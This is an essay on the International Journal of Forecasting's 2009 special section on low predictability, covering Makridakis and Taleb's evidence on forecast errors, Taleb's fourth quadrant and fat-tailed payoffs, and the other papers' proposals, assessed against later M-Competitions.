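# The International Journal of Forecasting's 2009 special section on low predictability, and the dispute over forecasting catastrophes that followed

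## The 2009 special section and the evidence it opened with

In October 2009 the *International Journal of Forecasting*, published by the International Institute of Forecasters, ran eleven papers under the heading "Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability". Spyros Makridakis and Nassim Taleb edited them. Makridakis, an emeritus professor at the business school INSEAD, had spent some thirty years measuring the accuracy of business forecasts. Taleb, a former options trader, had published *The Black Swan*, a book about high-impact events that the observer did not foresee, in 2007. They argued that people forecast economies, markets, businesses and illnesses badly, and that nobody can reliably say how large the errors will be. If the second point holds, anyone preparing for a banking crisis or an epidemic has to decide without a trustworthy probability. Forecasters and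 statisticians have argued about that ever since, often in the same journal.

The editors planned the special section before the crash of 2008. They announced it in the journal's first issue of that year, in Makridakis and Taleb's *Special issue on decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (2008). The research blog Decision Science News posted the call for papers on 4 March, under the title *What to do when you cannot forecast?*, with a June deadline. Lehman Brothers failed in September. In the call, the editors compared the subprime losses of 2007 with the lending crises of 1982, 1989–91 and 1997, and wrote that nobody had predicted any of them "even a couple of months in advance". By the time they wrote their introduction, they could add Lehman, the insurer AIG and most of the Icelandic economy to the list.

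In the special section, the journal gave an insider space to discuss the failure of forecasting. Makridakis told the International Institute of Forecasters, for its profile *Spyros Makridakis* (2020), how he and three colleagues set up the institute in 1979. According to the University of Nicosia (2025), he was also the journal's founding editor-in-chief and remained an editor until 2001. He had been making a version of the section's argument since the 1970s. In an interview with Fildes and Nikolopoulos (2006), in *Spyros Makridakis*, he recalled a company whose forecaster would not use the Box–Jenkins method, then the most respected technique, because he could not explain it to his boss. The method fits a model in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier errors. Makridakis set out to measure how much accuracy the company was losing, and found that simple methods did as well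 or better on 111 real series. One leading statistics journal refused the paper, and when the Royal Statistical Society took it, eminent statisticians told him he had got his result because he was a poor statistician. So he organised the M-Competition, in which experts in each method produced the forecasts, and got the same result. He told his interviewers, five years before the special section, that "a good forecaster should increase the user's uncertainty".

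These are the eleven papers, in the order that EconPapers' *International Journal of Forecasting* gives:

- *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, the introduction, by Makridakis and Taleb
- *System economics*, by David Orrell and Patrick McSharry, on models of complex systems
- *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant*, by Taleb, on which decisions forecast errors can ruin
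- *Fast and frugal forecasting*, by Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer, on rules of thumb
- *Limits to forecasting in personalized medicine*, by John Ioannidis
- *Diagnoses by general practitioners*, by Waltraud Fink, Vilen Lipatov and Martin Konitzer, on how far anyone can rely on them
- *Forecasting and uncertainty in the economic and business world*, by Makridakis, Robin Hogarth and Anil Gaba
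- *Enhancing the scenario method*, by George Wright and Paul Goodwin, on planning for several possible futures
- *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, by Kesten Green, J. Scott Armstrong and Willie Soon
- *Diagnostics cannot have much power against general alternatives*, by David Freedman, on testing statistical models
- *Living in a world of low levels of predictability*, the closing paper, by Makridakis and Taleb

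### Coins, rain and the naive benchmark

Makridakis and Taleb (2009) open their introduction, *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, with a case in which nobody can forecast well. If a fair coin is flipped ten times, the best forecast is five heads, but the chance of exactly five is 252/1,024, or 0.246, so the forecast is wrong about three times in four. This does not matter, because the chance of every other result can also be calculated. When Makridakis and Taleb simulated the ten flips 10,000 times, the distribution of errors matched the theory almost exactly.

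This is possible because the flips are independent of one another and the chance of heads never changes. Under those conditions the errors come close to the bell-shaped normal curve, and they become rarer very quickly as they get larger. Statisticians call such a quantity thin-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are so rare that no single observation matters much to the total. Human height is the usual example. In a fat-tailed quantity, such as deaths in wars, a few extreme observations can dominate the total.

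Their next example is daily rain in Amsterdam, over 13,648 days from 1971 to 2008. Rain fell on 50.6% of those days, so treating each day as a separate coin flip would do little better than chance. But wet days cluster, and the rule "tomorrow will be like today" was right 69.4% of the time. Such a simple rule is a naive benchmark, used to identify more complex methods that cannot beat it. The rule's errors also closely matched their theoretical distribution, and the two editors concluded that for questions like rain or no rain, "uncertainty can be estimated reliably".

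That concession matters more than they suggested. A binary forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen. It can be wrong often, but the size of each error is limited. In the rain data, the worst possible error is mistaking a wet day for a dry one. Any trouble fat tails cause must come from forecasts of amounts, and the rain data contain none.

### How accurate the forecasts were

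Makridakis and Taleb took their evidence on forecast accuracy from two of the M-Competitions, held in 1982 and 2000, which together covered 4,004 time series, mostly from business, finance and economics. They measured each forecast error as a percentage and averaged the errors over all the series.

| Method | 1 period ahead | 6 periods | 18 periods | Average, 1–18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
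| Naive: repeat the latest value | 11.7% | 18.9% | 24.6% | 17.9% |
| Naive, adjusted for the season | 10.2% | 16.9% | 22.1% | 16.0% |
| Single exponential smoothing | 9.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% | 15.0% |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 8.7% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Box–Jenkins | 9.2% | 14.9% | 19.8% | 14.2% |

Single exponential smoothing averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. The damped version adds the recent trend but lets it fade. A related method that extends the trend at full strength did considerably worse, because trends in real data tend not to last.

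Damped smoothing reduces the naive method's error by 4.3 percentage points, or about a quarter. Nearly half of that reduction comes from adjusting for seasonality. Box–Jenkins, a far more complex method, is slightly less accurate than damped smoothing.

The editors called these errors "huge", and an average miss of 19% eighteen periods out is large for a firm deciding how much stock to hold. They also wrote, on the first page, that scientific forecasters are often no more accurate than simple benchmarks, but every method in their own table beats the naive one. The table supports the narrower finding that sophisticated methods were no more accurate than simpler ones. That finding is now dated, since Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, reported that better model-selection procedures have made Box–Jenkins competitive.

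Makridakis and Taleb relied on other people's studies for their evidence on human judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians with simple statistical rules and found that the rules predicted better. A review of 136 such comparisons in 2000 found that the rules generally did at least about as well as the clinicians, with no systematic exceptions. Makridakis and Taleb also wrote that fund managers do no better than a random choice of shares. A fund that beats the market thirteen years in a row is little evidence of skill, because if 8,192 (2^13) funds each have an even chance every year, luck alone should produce one such record. These findings are good evidence against paying for experts, but weaker evidence that the future is unpredictable, since the rules in Meehl's comparisons did predict better than the clinicians.

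### How large the errors could be

The editors acknowledged that the competition series were too short to show how forecast errors are distributed. So they turned to four long series: the Amsterdam rain, daily temperatures in Paris from 1900 to 2007, the Dow Jones index of American shares over the same years, and the share price of the bank Citigroup from 1977 to 2008. For the daily changes in temperature and in the Dow, the forecast was again the naive one, that tomorrow's value equals today's.

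On 184 of the 29,339 trading days in the Dow series, the index's change was more than four standard deviations (roughly, four times the typical departure) from the daily average. A normal curve would give about two such days, though the editors wrote, with slight overstatement, that there should be none. The fifteen worst days and the fifteen best were between 6.4 and 21.2 standard deviations from the average, distances that a normal curve would not produce in billions of years. The Paris temperature series has no comparable extremes, with no daily change above 11.2 degrees in 108 years.

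Counting extreme days is a crude test, though, and in a footnote the editors explained why. Argentina's currency hardly moved for a decade in the 1990s and then jumped. That is one extreme day, and a count would barely register it, yet it was the only day that mattered. They preferred kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. To compute it, take each observation's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power, and average the results:

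kurtosis = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

An observation one standard deviation from the mean counts as 1 in that average, and an observation ten standard deviations away counts as 10,000. The average is 3 for a normal distribution, and many programs subtract 3 so that the result is zero. The editors' figures seem to have the 3 subtracted, because the editors describe a decade with a value of 1.89 as close to normal with slightly fat tails.

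The five largest daily changes in the Paris temperature account for 3.6% of its kurtosis, while the five largest daily moves in the Dow over more than a century account for 38%. Measuring changes over a week or a month instead of a day lowers the kurtosis of the temperature series, as one would expect when many small independent shocks average out, but it does not lower the kurtosis of the Dow.

The kurtosis also changes from one decade to the next. It was 1.89 in the 1970s and 68.84 in the 1980s. Much of that jump probably comes from one day, 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6%, still its largest one-day fall according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. In a decade of about 2,500 trading days, a single day twenty standard deviations out would add 20⁴/2,500, or 64, to the kurtosis, which is most of the 1980s figure. An analyst who had carefully measured the 1970s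 would have had no warning of this.

The editors took the high figure for the 1980s to mean, in part, that the distribution was "too tall in the middle". This is a common misreading of kurtosis. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, explained that kurtosis carries almost no information about the peak and that its only clear meaning concerns the tails. The error does not affect the editors' argument, which depended on the tails.

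Other features of the Dow make its errors hard to estimate. The standard deviation of its daily changes ranged from 0.65% in the 1960s to 1.85% in the 1930s, so one decade's figure is a poor guide to the next. Large moves also cluster. Between 15 September and 1 December 2008, the changes on more than half of all trading days fell outside three standard deviations. Citigroup's shares were even more volatile. They typically moved about 2.3% a day, but in September 2008 they lost 34.7% in just over a week and then gained 42.7% in two days.

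### Two claims, and how far four series carry them

Makridakis and Taleb tended to conflate two claims, that forecasts are inaccurate and that nobody can know the size of their errors. Their own examples show that either can be true without the other. The forecast of five heads is usually wrong, but its errors are fully understood. "Same as yesterday" was an excellent forecast for the Argentine currency for ten years, yet its record of tiny errors gave the forecaster no information about the large one that was coming.

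The first claim was easy for the profession to accept. Mike Gilliland, who marketed forecasting software, welcomed the closing paper in SAS's *A new favorite forecasting article (by Makridakis and Taleb)* (2009). He reasoned that if accuracy has a ceiling, firms should stop making heroic efforts to exceed it and get a roughly right forecast as cheaply as they can. But to call a forecast roughly right, a firm must know roughly how wrong it might be, and according to the second claim, the firm does not know this.

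Later work on the competition data suggests that the second claim is too strong for ordinary business series. Makridakis and colleagues checked forecast ranges that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Ranges from standard methods sometimes contained it only 76.8% of the time, so forecasters who trusted them were badly overconfident. A newer method, which blends the ranges of several models, averaged 94.5% on the same data, so people can learn to measure this kind of uncertainty. But a 95% range doesn't show how bad the other 5% of outcomes will be, and for a fat-tailed quantity those outcomes cause most of the damage, so the improvement doesn't answer the editors' point about crashes.

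The introduction aimed to demonstrate limited predictability and high uncertainty in "practically all important areas of our lives". Four series are not enough to show that. Two are weather series and two are American share prices. One weather series is a binary question with well-behaved errors, and the other departs only mildly from the normal curve. The strong evidence of fat tails therefore comes entirely from the stock market, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had described wild price changes in 1963. The editors wrote, "In real life, most series behave like the DJIA" (the Dow), but gave no data for this. They reasoned that people influence prices and overreact to news, whereas physical laws constrain temperature. That may well partly explain share prices, but it is a poor guide to which series have fat tails, since physical laws also govern earthquakes and floods, two topics the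 editors had listed in their own call for papers.

The editors used one more data set, the heights of 1,078 fathers and their sons, but it weakens their case. Predicting a son's height from his father's leaves errors that are close to normal, with a 95% range of about 12 centimetres either way. The editors objected that the errors correlate strongly with the sons' heights, and inferred that nobody could estimate the uncertainty correctly. But this happens in every regression of the kind they ran. Sons who are unusually tall for their fathers tend to be tall, so the errors rise with the sons' heights even when the model is exactly right. The editors needed to test whether the errors vary with the *father's* height.

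A more modest version of their argument still holds. As they pointed out, most series that matter to a business or a government contain a few hundred observations at most. That is too few to verify that the tails are thin, since the Dow looked calm in the 1970s even with ten times as many. This is a reason to be cautious about any short record, even if most series are not like the Dow. Makridakis later moved closer to this position. In the 2020 survey, he and his colleagues put sales of toothbrushes, shoes and beer in a class whose uncertainty is "thin-tailed and measurable", and recessions in a class whose uncertainty is fat-tailed and hard to measure. They added that a product's sales can move from the first class to the second in a recession.

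## Taleb's fourth quadrant paper

On 14 September 2008, Taleb proposed a way to tell in advance whether forecast errors would be harmless or ruinous, in an essay for Edge, a website for scientists and other intellectuals. He recalled eight years later, in Edge's *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, that the essay appeared a few hours before Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) also complained that most contributors who submitted papers to the special section had tried to show that they could predict better.

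The essay drew nearly 600 comments and letters. Taleb reworked it into a technical draft, *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), which he was still revising in February 2009. The journal published the final version that October as *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant* (2009). In all three, he sorted decisions by what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose and by how fat the tails of the probability distribution are.

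### Payoffs and tails

A payoff is the gain or loss that a decision brings for each possible outcome. Taleb called a payoff simple if it depends only on whether a defined event happens. A bet on an election is simple, because it pays the same after a landslide as after a narrow win. A payoff is complex if the size of the outcome matters too, as it does for an investor or an insurer. The draft expresses both with one formula:

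expected payoff = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of outcome x, and f(x) is what the decision-maker gains or loses if x occurs. For a simple payoff, f(x) is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, so the integral is the probability of passing the threshold, called the exceedance probability. For an ordinary investment, f(x) = x, and each outcome counts in proportion to its size. With borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), f(x) can grow faster than x, so extreme outcomes count for even more.

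With a complex payoff, someone can forecast an event correctly and still lose money. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) retold a story about a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise, while holding a position that profits if it falls. The position is consistent with the forecast if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%. It will probably rise, but the average outcome is a fall of 1.1%.

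Crossing the two kinds of payoff with thin and fat tails gives four cells:

| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin tails | First quadrant, "extremely safe": casino bets, some medical decisions | Second quadrant, safe: sums that depend on how long people live |
| Fat tails | Third quadrant, safe: a fixed-sum bet that shares will fall below a set level | Fourth quadrant, dangerous: insurance against catastrophes, epidemics, derivatives, investing with borrowed money |

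In the Edge essay, Taleb numbered the second and third quadrants the other way round. Lifespans show why he thought a complex payoff was safe when tails are thin. In the insurance tables he used, a newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live to about 79. A woman who reaches 79 can expect another ten years, and one who reaches 90 another 4.7. A pension fund pays more the longer she lives, but the number of extra years it might have to pay for falls as she ages.

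Using the map requires knowing whether a distribution's tail is thin or fat, and a short record cannot show which. Taleb proposed treating an unknown tail as fat, because mistaking a fat tail for a thin one does far more damage than the reverse. The rule is sensible for a bank, but because so many records are short, it puts a great many decisions in the fourth quadrant, and the map does little to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

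Payoffs can also be hard to classify. Two days after the essay appeared, the economist Arnold Kling, writing on Econlib, gave a backup generator as an example of a simple payoff with a fat tail, because its benefits are clear but a power cut could last longer than any on record. But the generator's value depends on the size of the event, in this case how long the power stays off, so his example seems to belong in the fourth quadrant.

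Kling also disputed Taleb's diagnosis of the mortgage crisis. He thought that history made the fall in house prices plausible, and that lenders had changed the payoff. A loan with a 20% down payment, held by one bank, is fairly straightforward. Lenders had moved to loans with little or no down payment and split the default risk unevenly among the buyers of complicated securities. If Kling was right, the crisis supports Taleb's view that the exposure matters more than the forecast, though it is poor evidence for fat tails in house prices.

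### What 43 price series show

Taleb's evidence was daily prices of shares, currencies, interest rates and commodities, which he believed covered about 98% of the volume traded on the world's markets. He wrote in the draft that there were 38 series, but his table lists 43. For each series, he calculated how much of the kurtosis came from the largest daily move. He expected that share to be about 0.6% in 10,000 observations from a normal distribution, and raised the figure to 0.8% in the 2020 book.

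| Series | Years of data | Share of kurtosis from one day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silver | 46 | 94% |
| S&P 500 (American shares) | 56 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 79% |
| Nikkei (Japanese shares) | 23 | 72% |
| Sugar | 48 | 30% |
| Yen against the dollar | 38 | 27% |
| Gold | 35 | 4% |
| Wheat | 49 | 2% |

For the S&P 500, the day was again the crash of October 1987. Without it, the index's kurtosis would drop from 38 to about 8 or 9.

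The famous cases are not typical, since one day supplies more than half the kurtosis in only seven of the 43 series and less than a tenth in nineteen. Taleb had written in the Edge essay that a single day accounted for 70–90% in a group that included sugar, the yen and American deposit rates, but none of those three exceeds 31% in the draft's table. A series with a low share can still be risky. Gold's kurtosis is 11.9, far above the normal distribution's 3, and many days contribute to it.

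The share of kurtosis due to the largest move also depends on the period. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) repeats the calculation on a longer S&P series, apparently about 23,000 days. Removing the largest move lowers the kurtosis by only 29%, from 21.5 to 15.4, probably because the longer record includes the violent markets of the 1930s. This undercuts the 79% figure as a fact about American stocks, but it supports Taleb's main point that no sample gives a stable measure of the tail.

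Taleb went further and concluded that the true kurtosis was infinite, as it is for any power law with a tail exponent of 4 or less. The kurtosis of a sample is always finite, but it jumps whenever a new extreme is added. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) makes the fair objection that a high sample kurtosis does not show that the true value is infinite. For example, a variant of the gamma distribution can have an arbitrarily high kurtosis without a power-law tail.

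Taleb's table also fits badly with his claim that these series, like the Dow, look no more normal when one measures changes over weeks or months. In 37 of the 43 series, kurtosis is lower for 66-day changes than for daily ones, and for the S&P 500 it falls from 38.2 to 5.1. He replied, in effect, that kurtosis tends to drop in small samples even when its true value is infinite, and then leaps after the next large move. That is correct, and 56 years contain only about 210 periods of 66 days, too few to show whether his claim is true.

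Taleb also tested whether past extremes help predict later ones. For each series, he added up the deviations larger than 7% in one year and compared the total with the next year's. He found no relation, although the average size of ordinary moves in one year did predict the next year's average. Many of these series rarely move 7%, so the test had little chance of finding a pattern. The result is still a reason to distrust a safety margin based on the worst loss so far.

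### Why a catastrophe has no typical size

Suppose someone learns only that a normally distributed quantity has exceeded six standard deviations. Its average value in such cases is about 6.2, so the threshold tells them almost everything about the size. Fat tails work differently. In a power law, the probability of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = Cx^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. Doubling x always divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. To find the average outcome beyond a threshold K, multiply each value beyond K by its probability density, αCx^(−α−1), integrate from K to infinity, and divide by the probability of exceeding K. For α above 1, the result is

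mean beyond K = Kα/(α − 1)

With α = 3, the average outcome above 10 is 15, and the average above 1,000 is 1,500. With α = 2, the average is always twice the threshold. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. In the essay, Taleb guessed that a war that kills more than 5 million people should kill around 10 million, and one that kills more than 500 million should kill a billion, which corresponds to α = 2.

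Taleb checked the pattern by pooling the 43 price series and measuring moves in mean deviations, the average absolute size of a move. Moves larger than 3 averaged 4.2, those larger than 10 averaged 13.9, and those larger than 20 averaged 35.9. The ratio of average to threshold does not shrink towards 1, as it would for the gamma distribution, so this is better evidence for a power law than the kurtosis is. But only six moves exceeded 20, and pooling lets a few series with unusually extreme moves dominate the largest values. Taleb overstated the result in the draft's text, where he gave averages of about 5 and 18 for thresholds of 3 and 10. His table implies an α of about 3.5 at those thresholds, while the figures in the text imply about 2.4, a much fatter tail.

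This is why Taleb thought that predicting a crisis was not enough. He wrote that the investment bank Morgan Stanley foresaw a credit crisis but not its extent, and needed rescuing. The investor Jeremy Grantham objected that the crisis was not a Black Swan, because bubbles always burst, in a passage that a reader posted under Naked Capitalism's *Taleb Presentation on the Fourth Quadrant* (2009). Taleb largely agreed, and had written in the draft that a careful observer could have seen the banks' fragility. They differ over how useful it is to forecast that a bubble will burst without knowing how bad the damage will be.

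Taleb drew a harsher conclusion about prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. He wrote that they might work for an election but elsewhere are "for fools", since a contract on "a war" pays the same for a skirmish and a world war. Robin Hanson, an economist and a leading advocate of these markets, replied in the comments on Econlib that Taleb had offered no theoretical or empirical support, and asked whether such a claim deserved a reply. Taleb had given a theoretical reason, but no data on how the markets had performed.

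A market can also narrow the gap by listing contracts at several thresholds, such as more than 1,000 deaths and more than 10,000. The average of a positive quantity equals the integral of its exceedance probability over all thresholds, so closely spaced contracts can approximate the average but miss the part from thresholds above the highest one listed. How much they miss depends on the tail exponent, α. For a power law that starts at 1, contracts up to 10 capture 95% of the average if α is 2, but only 47% if α is 1.2. Taleb's objection is therefore strong for the fattest tails and fairly weak for moderate ones, provided traders can price the remote contracts sensibly.

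### What an error in the exponent does

Even someone who accepts the power law has to estimate its exponent, α. If losses start at 1 and follow P(X > x) = x^(−α), the tail loss above 10 is the probability of exceeding 10 multiplied by the average loss when that happens.

| | α = 3 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of exceeding 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average loss beyond 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Tail loss | 0.015 | 0.2 |

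Lowering α by one multiplies the tail loss by 13, or by 133 at a threshold of 100. This sensitivity is why Taleb advises against predicting remote payoffs, though not necessarily ordinary ones.

Most of the thirteenfold increase comes from the probability, which rises tenfold, while the average loss rises by only a third. So a forecaster who gives only a probability is also badly wrong, and Taleb's "safe" label for simple payoffs needs qualifying. Someone who sells a bet on a remote event at odds of 1,000 to 1, when the true chance is 1 in 100, will lose money over time, but the maximum loss on each bet protects the seller.

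The evidence does not settle whether an error of 1 in α is realistic. Taleb reported more than 40,000 estimates of α from samples of different economic variables, with a mean absolute error above 1. But nobody knows the true α of a real price series, and some of the spread must come from real differences between the variables, which he called extremely significant. In the 2020 book he wrote that a good estimate of α does not need a large sample. The theory there assumes data that follow an exact power law, and for 100 such observations with α = 3 it gives a typical error of about 0.3. Real data follow a power law only beyond some point, if at all, and the analyst has to choose that point, so the error in practice is larger than the theoretical one.

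Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations, seems a natural remedy, but Taleb dismissed it in a footnote to the draft. He wrote that it still depends on the unknown α and "works better on computers than in the real world". He added that it had failed completely in the crisis, but cited no test. He was right that the method depends on α, but an analyst can also use it to find a range of plausible values of α and calculate the tail loss for each, which is more informative than a single figure. Taleb recommended something similar, varying α to see how exposed a portfolio is, and he later relied on extreme value theory in his work on pandemics.

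### Leaving the fourth quadrant

Taleb reasoned that people cannot change the distribution of outcomes but can often change their payoff. The most direct way is to cap it. If a contract limits the loss to 10, the decision-maker no longer needs to know whether the damage would have been 15 or 1,500. An investor can buy insurance or use what Taleb called a "barbell", putting most of the money in something very safe, such as short-term government debt, and the rest in very risky assets. With 90% in government debt and 10% at risk, the portfolio can lose at most about a tenth of its value, and the risky part can still bring a large gain.

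His other advice was to hold reserves and avoid debt. He compared spare capital to a second kidney, which looks wasteful until the first one fails. On one day in August 2007, he wrote, the bank Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its usual number of transactions, and he asked whether 29 times would have broken the system. Borrowing uses up the margin that would absorb such a surprise. He thought people could often tell which way a surprise would go, even without knowing its probability. A biotech company mostly faces unexpected gains and a bank mostly unexpected losses, so only the bank needs a cap.

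All this costs money, and Taleb gave no rule for how much to spend. In the worked example, a fair premium for insuring the part of any loss above 10 is 0.005 if α is 3, but 20 times as much, 0.1, if α is 2. The buyer of a cap passes the uncertainty about α to the insurer, who still has to set a price and stay solvent. It is also unclear how much a bank should hold in reserve, because one with enough capital for every conceivable loss cannot lend much. Taleb's advice is most convincing where protection is cheap or the alternative is ruin.

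Insurers could not leave the fourth quadrant, because their business is covering other people's losses. Alan Mills, an actuary and family doctor, addressed this problem in *Should Actuaries Get Another Job?* (Mills, 2009), published in a newsletter of the Society of Actuaries. He accepted that most actuarial work supports fourth-quadrant decisions, and noted that by 1990 the cost of Medicare, the American health programme for older people, was 7.39 times the original projection. He proposed that actuaries keep making the point forecasts they need to set premiums, but publish their track records and wide ranges of uncertainty alongside them.

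Mills also described how health insurers try to limit their losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It covers very expensive individual patients, but not a high total of claims. Insurers remain in danger because one event, such as an epidemic, can produce a great many claims at once. Mills's explanation, that sums of fat-tailed quantities are fat-tailed too, is not quite right, because a capped claim no longer has a fat tail, and many independent capped claims add up to a fairly predictable total. Taleb noted in the draft that a large collection of capped claims can be almost as dangerous as an uncapped one.

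Taleb listed epidemics, terrorism and climate among the complex payoffs, but most of his remedies come from portfolio management. A contract can limit a financial loss, but not the number of deaths. A government can stockpile vaccines or keep hospital beds empty, much as Taleb recommends holding spare capital, but it has to form some view of how large an epidemic might be to decide how many beds it needs.

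## What the other papers proposed, and how it has held up

Some of Taleb's fellow contributors explained why a model that fits past data deserves little trust, and two psychologists recommended rules so simple that they need hardly any data. Others looked for ways to plan without forecasts, as a government must when it has to decide how many hospital beds to keep empty but has no forecast it can trust.

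### Models that fit the past

A model can fit the past closely and still predict badly. In *Fast and frugal forecasting*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) showed this by fitting curves of increasing complexity to New York's daily temperatures for 2004. A curve with 25 adjustable terms missed the 2004 temperatures by 4.3 °F on average, compared with 5.1 °F for a smoother curve with four terms, but the smoother curve predicted 2005 better. The complex curve had fitted random variation in the 2004 weather, which statisticians call overfitting.

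Testing a model on new data will usually expose overfitting, but false assumptions are harder to detect. Every statistical model rests on assumptions, for example that the observations are independent of one another. Analysts check them with diagnostic tests, such as looking for patterns in the model's errors. The statistician David Freedman, who died before the special section appeared, showed in *Diagnostics cannot have much power against general alternatives* (2009) that these tests have little chance of detecting a false assumption unless the analyst can specify fairly narrowly how it might be false.

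Suppose, for example, that someone flips a fair coin 99 times, then sets the hundredth result to heads if a secret selection of the earlier flips contains an odd number of heads, and to tails otherwise. The last result depends completely on the others, but to anyone who doesn't know the selection, the record looks just like 100 independent flips. A test that rarely raises a false alarm will detect the dependence almost as rarely. A simpler pattern, such as each flip tending to repeat the one before, is easy to detect because the analyst knows what to look for.

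Freedman also found that even when observations are independent, tests cannot in general determine whether they all come from the same distribution. Anyone who estimates the probability of extreme events from past data assumes that the observations do. An analyst can test whether a bank's borrowers are likely to all default together, but data from ten calm years will contain no example of this, so the test will find no problem. Freedman thought this kind of uncertainty would be hard to reduce without external calibration, meaning evidence from outside the model and its data.

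Orrell and McSharry (2009) argued in *System economics* that economies and the atmosphere are hard to predict because no simple law governs them. A model's equations are therefore only approximations, and small changes in their parameters can alter the results a great deal. The companion article, *A Systems Approach to Forecasting* (2009), advised forecasters to judge the risk of a crisis rather than its timing. Orrell and McSharry also wanted economists to learn from systems biology, in which drug developers combine information from many sources. The advice about timing is sensible, but combining more sources fits poorly with Freedman's result, because it usually adds assumptions that nobody can check.

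In *Limits to forecasting in personalized medicine*, Ioannidis (2009) reported that researchers had robustly validated few of the many factors that might predict the course of a disease, and that even fewer had made a convincing difference to patients' health. According to Makridakis and Taleb's summary, Fink, Lipatov and Konitzer noted that only 10% of primary care consultations lead to a confirmed diagnosis. Doctors can therefore miss appendicitis or bleeding in the brain when the symptoms are common and vague, and the paper recommended diagnostic protocols to help catch such cases.

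### Simple rules, and the competitions since 2009

Goldstein and Gigerenzer's "fast and frugal" rules are designed to leave out most of the available information. One of their examples, from a study by two marketing researchers, is a clothing retailer that wants to know which of its 2,330 customers will buy again. Managers in the industry assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for 39 weeks would not buy again. The study compared this rule with a statistical model that estimates how often customers buy and how soon they leave, with four parameters fitted to 40 weeks of sales. Over the next 40 weeks, the managers' rule classified 83% of the customers correctly and the model 75%. The rule was also more accurate on airline data, by 77% to 74%, and tied with the model on online music data.

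The rule has an advantage because it estimates nothing from the sample, so an unusual sample cannot distort it. But it depends on managers already knowing a good cut-off from experience. These managers used 39 weeks, and the best possible cut-off turned out to be 40. A firm in a new market would have no such experience to draw on.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer also gave an example from investing, in which fourteen methods for choosing a portfolio failed to do consistently better than dividing the money equally. With 25 assets, the standard method would need about 250 years of data to outperform equal division. If scarce data explain the success of simple rules, more complex methods should do better where data are plentiful, and the later M-Competitions largely bear this out.

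Makridakis and his colleagues ran the M4 Competition in 2018 on 100,000 series. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. His forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of three simple smoothing methods. The six entries that used machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark. Two years later, the M5 used 42,840 series of Walmart sales, and machine learning methods were clearly the most accurate. The winning entry averaged several models built from decision trees and was about 22% more accurate than the best simple benchmark. Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, so a typical user of complex methods would still have done better with exponential smoothing.

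The M6 competition, which ran from 2022 to 2023, had a different result for share prices. Teams had to forecast how 100 shares and funds would rank against one another, and most did worse than a forecast that gave every asset the same chance of each rank. The 2009 finding that sophisticated methods are no more accurate than simple ones is therefore out of date for retail sales, where a model can learn from thousands of related products, but it is still a good guide to markets.

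None of this helps much with catastrophes. In the part of the M5 that scored forecasts of uncertainty, the highest sales level teams had to estimate was one that sales should exceed on about one day in 200.

### Planning without a forecast

Wright and Goodwin asked what an organisation should do when nobody can give a reliable probability for an event that would matter greatly. A common answer is scenario planning. A team lists the forces that might affect the organisation, groups those that influence one another, and picks the two groups that combine the most impact with the most uncertainty. The team then takes two possible outcomes for each group and writes a story leading from the present to each of the four combinations. Managers check how their strategy would fare in all four.

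Wright and Goodwin thought that this procedure could leave planners overconfident. A chain of causes makes a story feel more likely, although every added step makes it less likely. Teams also tend to build their stories from what they already believe or have recently seen in the news. An event with no visible cause in the present, such as a meteor strike, never enters the stories at all. They proposed four changes:

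- Work backwards from the organisation's objectives. Planners estimate the best and worst possible profit, for example, and keep making both more extreme until nobody can think of a plausible cause. It helps to imagine that the bad result has already happened, because people in a 1989 experiment thought of more causes that way.
- Start from people's motives. Planners should ask what competitors, regulators and customers want and how they would react, if necessary by acting out their roles. In an earlier study, students who role-played six conflicts predicted the outcomes accurately.
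- Draw up a separate list of crises that the stories cannot reach, such as accidents or malicious rumours. One team can play an adversary who is trying to damage the organisation.
- Judge each strategy by whether managers can expand or shrink it quickly, whether it diversifies the business, and whether they can insure against its worst results.

They illustrated the method with a London taxi firm whose owners worry about competition from underground trains and buses. A 30-minute train journey is unlikely to fall below 20 minutes within a few years, but bag searches after a terrorist attack could make it much longer, so the firm should check whether it could quickly put more taxis on the road.

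Wright and Goodwin were right to ask what could cause a dramatic fall in demand. But the answer depends on who takes part in the exercise, and their example followed the owners' view that the competition was trains and buses. In 2012 Uber started operating in London, and the taxi trade had a new kind of competitor. Wright and Goodwin offered the example as a demonstration, and gave no evidence that firms using the revised method make better decisions.

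They also suggested filtering their list of crises by likelihood and impact, which requires the probability judgments they had called unreliable and wanted to avoid. They acknowledged that nobody had worked out how much preparation is worth its cost and that no organisation can prepare for everything, so they settled on flexibility, diversification and insurance. Each of these has a cost too, as Taleb's reserves do.

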